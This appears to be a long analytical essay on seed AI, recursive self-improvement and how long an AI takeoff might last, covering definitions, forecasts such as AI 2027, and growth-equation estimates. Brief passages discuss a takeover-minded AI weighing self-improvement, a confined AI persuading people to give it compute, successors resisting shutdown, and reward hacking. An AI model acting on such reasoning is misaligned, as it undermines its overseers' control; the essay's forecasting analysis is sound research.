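Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AGI could reach a mild form of superintelligence even if recursion added nothing. They count about 30 levels and sublevels at which an AI could improve, including hardware, learning and code. They expect diminishing returns at each one, so they assume each gives only a twofold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is 2³⁰, or about a billion. An AI that started at the level of one person would then equal a billion people, which they regard as more than humanity's combined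 intelligence, since most people don't do research.

Their evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess, where adding processor cores and making each core faster have separate effects that multiply. This is thin support for 30 independent levels. If only 10 were independent, the total gain would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If all 30 were independent but each gave a gain of 20%, it would be 1.2³⁰, or about 240. The table of improvements also includes reward hacking, which would not make an AI more capable. Reward hacking means obtaining the reward signal without doing what the signal was supposed to measure.

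The meaning of a billionfold gain is also unclear. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves note that chess ratings rise extremely slowly as programs use more cores. A billion times as much computing therefore does not produce a billion times as much skill, and may not be equivalent to a billion people working together.

The argument is more convincing without the numbers. Many ordinary improvements can add up to a large one, so a system that starts at human level may not need a runaway loop to get well past human level. Such a system would probably also become better at finding improvements along the way, but the estimate leaves out this recursion to be conservative.

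### The objection from Good's definition

If a superintelligence can do all intellectual work, it can design AI, as Good pointed out. Every superintelligence therefore seems able to improve itself, which would make it a seed AI and leave the bottom-right cell empty.

A system far better than the best people at mathematics, programming, designing experiments and interpreting the results would probably be better at AI research too, since AI research draws on all of these. Bostrom's definition says "virtually all" fields, so an exception for AI design is possible but not very plausible. It makes more sense to accept that a superintelligence would be skilled at AI design and to ask what else self-improvement requires.

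| System | Skill at AI design | Access to code and compute | Works on itself or a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence locked in one computer | Superhuman | No | No |
| Superintelligence with ample compute, used only for medicine | Superhuman | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence building its successor | Superhuman | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Modest | Partial: its own code, but not the model's weights | Yes |

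The objection depends on two meanings of "can". A pianist without a piano can play in the sense that she knows how, but she can't play tonight. Similarly, the first system in the table has the skill for self-improvement but lacks the means, while the second has both but is doing something else. Neither is a seed AI under the test, because neither is changing itself or a successor. If skill alone were enough, we would need another term for systems whose self-improvement was under way.

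Access matters because even a brilliant designer needs compute to train and test a new model. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a confined AI could not upgrade its hardware and would have difficulty copying itself. It might also be unable to rewrite its code if its computer kept the code separate from the memory it could use. A superintelligence might overcome these barriers by finding improvements that need little compute or by persuading someone to give it more.

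Good's argument also has a gap even if the machine has full access. His definition compares the machine with individual people, but thousands of people design a modern AI, using the results of decades of research. A machine could be better than each of them and still make slower progress than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but that again takes compute.

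A system that is better than people at AI design may still be unable to design something better than itself. Chalmers stated the missing assumption in his "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham quotes. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if the difficulty of each further step grows faster than the designers' ability. Yampolskiy has suggested that there may be an upper limit to intelligence. A superintelligence close to such a limit would be the best AI designer in the world but would have almost no room left to improve.

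### Whether a rational AI would want to improve itself

A superintelligence with the skill and access to improve itself might still choose not to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro thought this unlikely. In a 2007 talk, he claimed that any system that acts rationally "will want to self-improve". His claim is plausible because greater ability helps with almost any goal. A system trying to cure a disease or earn money would generally do better if it were smarter.

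However, self-improvement has costs and risks, and a rational system would take them into account. Turchin and Denkenberger give a formula for an AI that is trying to take over from humanity, but the same reasoning works for other goals. Let p₁ be the chance of success without self-improvement, p₂ the chance of success after it, and p₃ the chance that the process doesn't destroy the system. The AI should leave itself alone if:

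p₁ > p₂ × p₃

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success as it is. Improving itself would raise this to 95%, but the attempt has a 20% chance of ruining it. Its overall chance of success would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% if it tried, so it should not try to improve itself.

Modifying itself could be a substantial risk for an AI. A program that edits its own code while running may crash, so it is safer to build a separate new version. But the new version might have different goals or resist being switched off, which would give the AI the same problem with its successor that people have with AI. Testing the new version also takes time, and a system with a deadline or a fast competitor may not have enough.

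An AI's goal also affects whether it will try to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to choose self-improvement if it is too weak for its task, wants complete certainty of success, or has an open-ended goal, such as improving human conditions. A system that only has to schedule next week's trains, and can already do so well, has little reason to redesign itself. Some AIs have no lasting goals of this kind. A chess engine, for example, picks good moves without planning to become a better engine.

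Even an AI that tried to improve itself might not aim for general intelligence, because its goal might require only narrow abilities. Omohundro's claim therefore doesn't hold for all AIs. It is most convincing for a system with an open-ended goal, plenty of time and a safe way to test changes.

The owners' motives may matter more than the AI's. A company with a superintelligence would have strong commercial reasons to use it for AI research, especially if its competitors were doing the same.

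### Which claims of independence survive

The two properties are independent in some respects but not in others:

- **A seed AI need not be superintelligent.** This is the most secure claim, because real programs have improved their ability to improve while remaining far below human level overall.
- **A seed AI need not become superintelligent.** Eurisko stalled, and a Gödel machine might never find a change it could prove. But the early systems had fixed language models or hand-built concepts, so they say little about whether a more capable seed AI would stall.
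- **A superintelligence need not come from recursive self-improvement.** This holds in principle. It is becoming less likely in practice, because AI already contributes to the research that produces new models.
- **A superintelligence need not be improving itself.** Its owners could withhold access, or it could be close to the limit of what is possible. Commercial pressure would make this hard to maintain if further improvement were possible.
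- **A superintelligence need not be good at AI design.** This claim fails, apart from the small exception that "virtually all" allows.

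## Fixing the start and end of a takeoff

If a seed AI becomes a superintelligence, the measured length of the takeoff depends on which events we choose as its start and end. "Takeoff will take two years" could mean two years from human-level AI to superintelligence, or two years from the automation of AI research to an economy that doubles every year. Forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give estimates decades apart. An estimate is hard to interpret unless it specifies a start, an end and a quantity to measure, such as the ability of the best AI or the size of the world economy.

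### Bostrom's speed classes

Bostrom's 2014 book starts the clock at human-level intelligence and stops it at superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists the book's classes:

- **Fast:** minutes to days
- **Moderate:** months or years
- **Slow:** decades or centuries

LessWrong classifies takeoffs differently, calling them "hard" if they last minutes, days or months and "soft" if they last years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but hard by LessWrong's. LessWrong also sets the end of a takeoff later, when the AI is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A superintelligence confined to one computer would have completed a takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but perhaps not by LessWrong's.

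Some people use "hard" and "soft" to describe how sudden the change is, which is separate from how long it takes. As AISafety.info points out, a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. An AI might go from human level to superintelligence in a month through hundreds of small improvements that take a few hours each, which would leave most people no time to react.

### Objections to Bostrom's endpoints

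In forum discussions of takeoff, critics have objected to both ends of Bostrom's definition. "Human level" is a poor starting point because an AI may reach it at very different times in different fields. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a takeoff measured from human-level mathematics could start years earlier than one measured from human-level memory.

"Superintelligence" is ambiguous too. It could mean an AI far more intelligent than individual people, or one far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The first might arrive years before the second.

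Critics also think superintelligence is too high a threshold for discussing seed AGI. A seed AGI could take over most of its own development long before it surpasses people at diplomacy or law, and anyone looking only for superintelligence would miss that change. But the threshold may be too low for questions about power, since an AI could be smarter than everyone and still be unable to stop its rivals.

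An alternative definition starts the takeoff when an AI can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world area of science, and ends it when an AI is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competitor. By that definition, the takeoff may already have begun, because agents can now do all the engineering on some AI research projects, though they can't yet do good research. The end point is useful for military or political planning but less useful for measuring intelligence, because it depends on the strength of the competitors and the equipment the AI controls.

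The human standard can also be fixed or moving. Bostrom's definition does not specify whether an AI has to exceed the people of 2014, the people alive when developers start training the first AGI, or people who have the latest AI tools. A fixed standard gives the takeoff a definite end, while a moving one is more useful for judging whether society can keep up.

### Measuring world output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth to define takeoff speed, instead of a start and end point. In his definition, which Cunningham quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

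Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a drastic change.

History gives some reason to expect the slow pattern. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years. But estimates of output that far back are rough, and nothing in the historical record resembles a machine that can do AI research.

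Christiano's definition is useful because it relies on output, which statisticians already measure, and doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. But it doesn't settle how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose output doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but it lasts 31 years if we count from the start of the first doubling and 7 if we count from the start of the four-year one.

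Output can also lag behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could develop gradually but have little effect on the economy until it is nearly advanced enough to transform it. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and its contribution quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output that starts at 100 will be 106 after one year, then 121, 172 and 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, and it had not doubled over any earlier four-year period. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though AI's contribution grew at a constant rate.

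### Why a few years can be fast or slow

Christiano expected his "slow" takeoff to take only a few years. That is slow compared with one machine becoming superintelligent over a weekend, but fast for a government, which may need that long to negotiate a treaty or pass a major law. In a forum argument over the terms, some people preferred to call such a takeoff "moderate", and others suggested dropping the labels and saying whether it would take years or decades. Stating the length of time is better, as long as the start and end are also defined.

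The labels also reflect a disagreement about where the change will happen. For Christiano, "fast" suggested a breakthrough within a small group, while "slow" suggested continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed along similar lines. According to AISafety.info, both expected very rapid change eventually, but Yudkowsky argued for a sudden, local process and Hanson for a more gradual one spread across many places. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was "very likely", so someone who predicts a slow takeoff may still expect the world to change beyond recognition within a decade.

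### One timeline, several answers

The following dates are invented, and each milestone occurs at the start of its year. The weak seed AGI has some ability in most fields but is worse than a typical adult, and it makes small improvements to its successor with a lot of human help.

| Milestone | Year | Time until superintelligence | Length on Bostrom's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak seed AGI | 2030 | 26 years | Slow |
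| Full automation of AI R&D | 2050 | 6 years | Moderate |
| Human-level AI | 2054 | 2 years | Moderate |
| Superintelligence | 2056 | None | None |

Two forecasters would both be right if one said that takeoff will take decades, counting from the weak seed AGI, and the other said two years, counting from human-level AI. Only the second is using Bostrom's starting point, but the first is estimating how long a seed AGI takes to become superintelligent.

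Moving the end has a similar effect. If the takeoff ends when an AI is better than everyone by any margin, it might end in mid-2054, six months after human-level AI. If the AI has to greatly exceed people who are themselves using advanced AI, the takeoff might not end until 2060.

The answer could change again if we measure takeoff by world output. Under Christiano's definition, the takeoff is slow if output doubles between 2052 and 2056 and doubles again during 2056. If companies instead adopt AI late, so that output grows by 3% a year until 2058 and then doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast, even though every date in the table stays the same.

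The invented timeline starts in 2030, but if a takeoff starts with a seed AI, a real one may already have begun, since the development operations at leading AI companies are early seed AIs in the broad sense. If narrow programs count, the takeoff began with Eurisko more than 40 years ago.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, has a much shorter takeoff. Its month-by-month scenario runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. The takeoff therefore lasts about a year if it starts when coding is automated, but little more than six months if it starts at human level.

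The scenario sets a demanding endpoint by defining superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its creators considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Readers have often mistaken 2027 for the median.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

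These figures are more useful for estimating when the takeoff might start than how long it will last. Most of the evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the important research, so it can't show how much progress would speed up once AI was doing all of it.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a more detailed model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones:

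- An **Automated Coder** can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** can fully automate AI R&D.
- A **Superintelligent AI Researcher** is further above the project's best human researcher than that person is above the median researcher, by a factor of two.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.
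- An **artificial superintelligence** is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition quantifies "greatly exceeds". If the median professional scored 100 on some test and the best person scored 130, a superintelligence would have to score 190. But it would have to do this across virtually all cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed scale for comparing these gaps.

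Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, used it to estimate the time from an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding, to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip development and of the wider economy.

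The results depend heavily on a few guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter, which determines whether doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete gets progressively easier, can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, trusted the model even less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff would begin.

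In the model, an early start also tends to go with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. If the necessary methods arrive late, companies may by then have so much compute that the takeoff is extremely fast. So a forecaster who moves the predicted start earlier doesn't necessarily have to predict a faster takeoff.

### Changes to the forecast in 2026

Forecasts of when a takeoff will start have moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group changed its forecasting model to allow for the time it takes to train an AI that uses each software improvement, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

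Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, the step between them will take less than a year.

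These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group had been unclear about this until August, when it decided to forecast the fastest technically feasible pace. If a government paused AI development for five years, the takeoff could take five years longer without showing that the technical forecast was wrong.

The definition of the starting point has changed, as well as the date. In *AI 2027*, a Superhuman AI Researcher could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The December 2025 model required it to be 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described it as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. That seems less demanding than the December 2025 definition and is close to what Cotra calls parity. If it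 is less demanding, forecasts could show AI reaching it sooner and then taking longer to reach superintelligence, even if the forecasters' views about the technology hadn't changed.

Some readers have also used a different milestone for the end of the takeoff. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the forecast of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as a forecast of superintelligence. But an AI that only matched the top experts would not meet the model's definition of superintelligence, which requires a wide margin over them.

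His main objection, which doesn't depend on the label, is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it can't show how quickly an AI that is superhuman at AI research would match top experts in everything else. People with long timelines usually expect this step to be slow, because developers would have to collect data from many other fields. Someone could therefore accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

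Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as some estimates suggest. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were really 7-fold, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution, so the full effect of AI is probably larger, but the poll still gives some reason to treat the 2027 date with caution.

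### Forecasts with other endpoints

Many forecasts cited in arguments about takeoff date only one milestone. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a user could ask such a system to "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to work alone. This milestone could mark the start of a takeoff. The forecast doesn't cover how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to build, so it is compatible with superintelligence in 2029 or in 2060.

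METR's simpler model predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI R&D by about 2032. If the remaining tasks originally took 1% of the working time and people still did them at the same speed, Amdahl's law implies that research could become at most 100 times as fast.

Writers associated with Epoch AI have often looked at the economy instead. In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu defined explosive growth as world output rising, within a year, to more than 30% above its previous maximum. At 30% a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in an Epoch AI article that most of AI's value would come from broad automation rather than R&D. A takeoff that ends with broad automation could last much longer than one that ends with a brilliant AI researcher, because it would include a lot of work outside AI laboratories.

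Expert forecasts depend heavily on how survey questions are worded. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task", but 2116 for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable". The two events sound similar, since occupations consist of tasks, but the dates are 69 years apart. The results also changed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year when it would reach a certain probability. Both medians are dates for something like human-level AI, so the gap between them doesn't measure the length of a takeoff. The survey also predates the recent acceleration in AI progress.

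Some of the newest forecasts use other endpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be counting down to, including AI taking over AI R&D, a visible AI takeover, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's forecast is about losing control, which could happen before AI greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. Christiano also defined "slow takeoff", but he did not mean by it that the danger was far away.

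Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts, at least for the next few years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, and so did superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between 6 and 18 months. These predictions were all about AI's near-term capabilities, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

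## Calculating the time from seed AI to superhuman AI

To forecast how long a takeoff will last, we need an equation for how fast AI improves AI. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the simplest version, as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort that people and the AI itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort brings only a small gain. As a seed AI gets better, it contributes more optimization power, but it also uses up the easy improvements, which raises recalcitrance. The rate rises only if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance.

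### The growth equation

The ratio doesn't give a time in years until someone puts numbers on both quantities. Most recent models combine them in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the efficiency of AI researchers, meaning how much research they can do with a fixed amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good researchers. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the starting pace, and the exponent p determines how the speed changes as A grows:

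- If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however high it already is.
- If p is between 0 and 1, A speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation gives an infinite A at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

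A thousandfold rise in A, which is about ten doublings, is a convenient yardstick. Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate held steady. Then k is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and the time for a thousandfold rise is:

t = (1000^(1−p) − 1) / ((1−p) × k)

For p = 0.5, the time is (31.6 − 1) / (0.5 × 0.69), or about 88 years. When p = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the time is instead ln(1000)/k, or about 10 years.

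| p | A from 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Total | Total if A starts 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 19.7 years | 62.4 years | 88 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.8 | 4.2 years | 6.7 years | 10.6 years | 21.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 5.4 years | 5.4 months |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 months |

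A modest change in p can lengthen the estimate from years to decades. The first tenfold rise takes about three times as long at p = 0.5 as at p = 1.5, but the last takes more than 300 times as long. Because the early stages differ much less, someone watching only the first few years might find it hard to tell which row is correct.

The times also depend on how fast A grows at the start. If A initially grows 12 times faster, at a rate that would double it in a month, every time in the table is divided by 12. A takeoff can therefore be quick even with p below 1, if growth starts fast enough and A does not have to rise too far.

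At p = 1.5, A passes 1,000 after 2.79 years and becomes infinite about a month later. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats the singularity as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before that date. The equation could still describe the relevant part of the growth well.

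### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to estimate p starts from an equation for research in general, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and a larger β means each advance slows the next one more.

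With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth in A slows down. AI changes this because its researchers are themselves software. Their number is the available compute, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, everything before the last term is a constant, k, which gives the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than offset the growing difficulty of the work.

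Economists usually report the returns to research effort, r, instead of p. To see what r measures, divide Jones's equation by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage growth rate proportional to L^λ / A^β. That rate stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so each doubling of researchers supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r:

r = λ/β

Doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers, who can then support r further doublings. Each doubling comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The two measures, p and r, cross 1 together because p = 1 + β(r − 1).

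However, r alone doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2 but p is only 1.25. Starting from the same pace as in the table, a thousandfold rise would take 2.8 years in the first case and 4.7 years in the second.

Ord writes r for the exponent p, so an r of 1.4 in his paper is not the same quantity as an r of 1.4 in most economic work on the subject.

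The substitution L = C × A also means that AI does all the research, which isn't true of an early seed AI. Suppose people contribute 99 units of research labour and AI contributes 1. Doubling A raises the total from 100 to 101, so there is almost no feedback. If AI contributes 99 units and people 1, doubling A nearly doubles the total. The equation therefore covers only the period after AI R&D is fully automated. It leaves out the time a weak seed AI takes to reach full automation, which may be much longer.

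Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper partly addresses this problem by modelling a mixture of human and AI labour, in which AI's share grows as it becomes more efficient. Their estimate for the whole process depends on how much automation initially speeds up progress, on r, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was unlikely to compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

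### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argued from earlier evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI in an Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area, and results by existing estimates of how fast software had improved.

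Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold, but the ranges are wide. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, both include values below 1, and one goes down to 0.38.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues worked out what the central estimates would mean if AI did all AI R&D. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The calculation then has three steps:

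1. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
2. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, since 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10.
3. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months.

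So within about a year and a half, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today, making as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year. With the same figures, A would rise a thousandfold in about 18 months, and the equation reaches its singularity at 19 months.

This calculation starts from today's pace of progress, although full automation might cause an immediate jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI R&D, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate depends on expert-level AI needing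 no more compute to run than today's models. Research would also speed up by much less than the workforce grew if the AI researchers had to share the same chips for experiments.

The average λ of 1.40 suggests a problem with the estimates. Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, so λ should be at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that each researcher becomes more productive as more are added. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They think the available data are too poor to measure λ and β separately, but hope the ratio r is still reasonably accurate.

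That is a problem for the 1.5-year figure, which depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. If we lower λ to 1 and keep r the same, β becomes 0.72 and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.28. Progress then takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, so the takeoff is slower, but the conclusion still holds.

### How much compute changes the answer

Counting papers leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth after November 2022. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models rose about threefold. They guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and gave it that weight when combining it with staff. The natural logarithm of efficiency rose by 1.1 a year and that of the combined inputs by about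 1.15, so r is just under 1.

Compute has a larger effect once AI does the research. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third, doubling only the number of AI researchers raises the total input by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, instead of 2. Ho and Whitfill note that every estimate of r then falls to a third of its previous value, which puts them all below 1. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63.

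We can apply the same correction to the averages that Chan and colleagues used. A third of 1.40 is 0.47, so p becomes 1 + 0.47 − 1.01, or 0.46. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a thousandfold rise in A would take about 34 years instead of 18 months. Both estimates use the same historical data and differ only in whether they assume a larger AI workforce can make full use of a fixed stock of chips. In practice companies keep buying more chips, which would shorten the 34-year estimate.

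Compute could matter even more than this. If every new idea needs an experiment and experiments can't be made to use less compute, then beyond some point extra researchers contribute nothing, whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour could largely replace compute in one model, but not in a second model where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

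### Other doubts about r

Some of the other errors in r would make it too high and some too low. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which carry information past intermediate layers and owe a lot to work on computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper would include much irrelevant research. Their measure of results is a single average growth rate, so it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

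Compute also grew quickly during the years the data cover. Some improvements that look like better software may have worked only because companies had more chips, and Chan and colleagues expect this to push estimates of r upwards. But most estimates leave out better tools and improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise r.

In the equation L = C × A, A should be inference efficiency, the amount of AI work that each unit of compute can do when a model is running. But the published estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, the amount of capability that each unit of compute produces in training. To use those estimates in the equation, we have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, which nobody has shown.

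Finally, economists have tested Jones's equation on economies where research grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that a company with infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This version fixes the problem but is harder to fit to data.

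The estimates are good enough to show that confidence in either direction is unjustified. The central values are above 1, but I would not put much weight on that, because correcting for compute alone is enough to bring them below 1.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists, states the threshold in a way that separates the links of the loop. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In words, the condition for acceleration is:

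(effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the rate of progress) / (growing difficulty of progress) > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up software progress by 1.2%. The numerator is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Dividing it by a difficulty term of 0.5 gives 1.2, so progress accelerates, while dividing it by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the acceleration fades. In Jones's equation, the numerator is λ and the denominator is β, so the condition for acceleration is the same as r > 1.

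Progress above this threshold is "self-sustaining" because it accelerates without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but it isn't sufficient, because progress could accelerate too slowly to count as one.

The paper also covers a wider loop through the economy. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data, and these improve AI further. Because each of these can affect the others, the economists put the effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which an improvement grows as it passes through all the loops together. Progress accelerates if this factor is above 1. The wider economy could therefore make progress accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, though building chip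 factories and data centres takes much longer than changing code.

The wider condition requires five more elasticities, and even the basic ones are uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their estimates "very loose". They are least certain about how much software progress would speed up as AI becomes more capable. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the obstacles that might end an acceleration early, so they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

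The idea of such a threshold is older than these models. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor. The reaction died away if each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grew by itself if each led to more than one. Yudkowsky described three corresponding outcomes for AI: a "fizzle", in which each gain takes so much more effort than the last that progress peters out; a "combustion", in which growth continues at a gradually rising rate, as in the world economy; and an "explosion". He didn't offer the reactor as evidence that AI would behave the same way.

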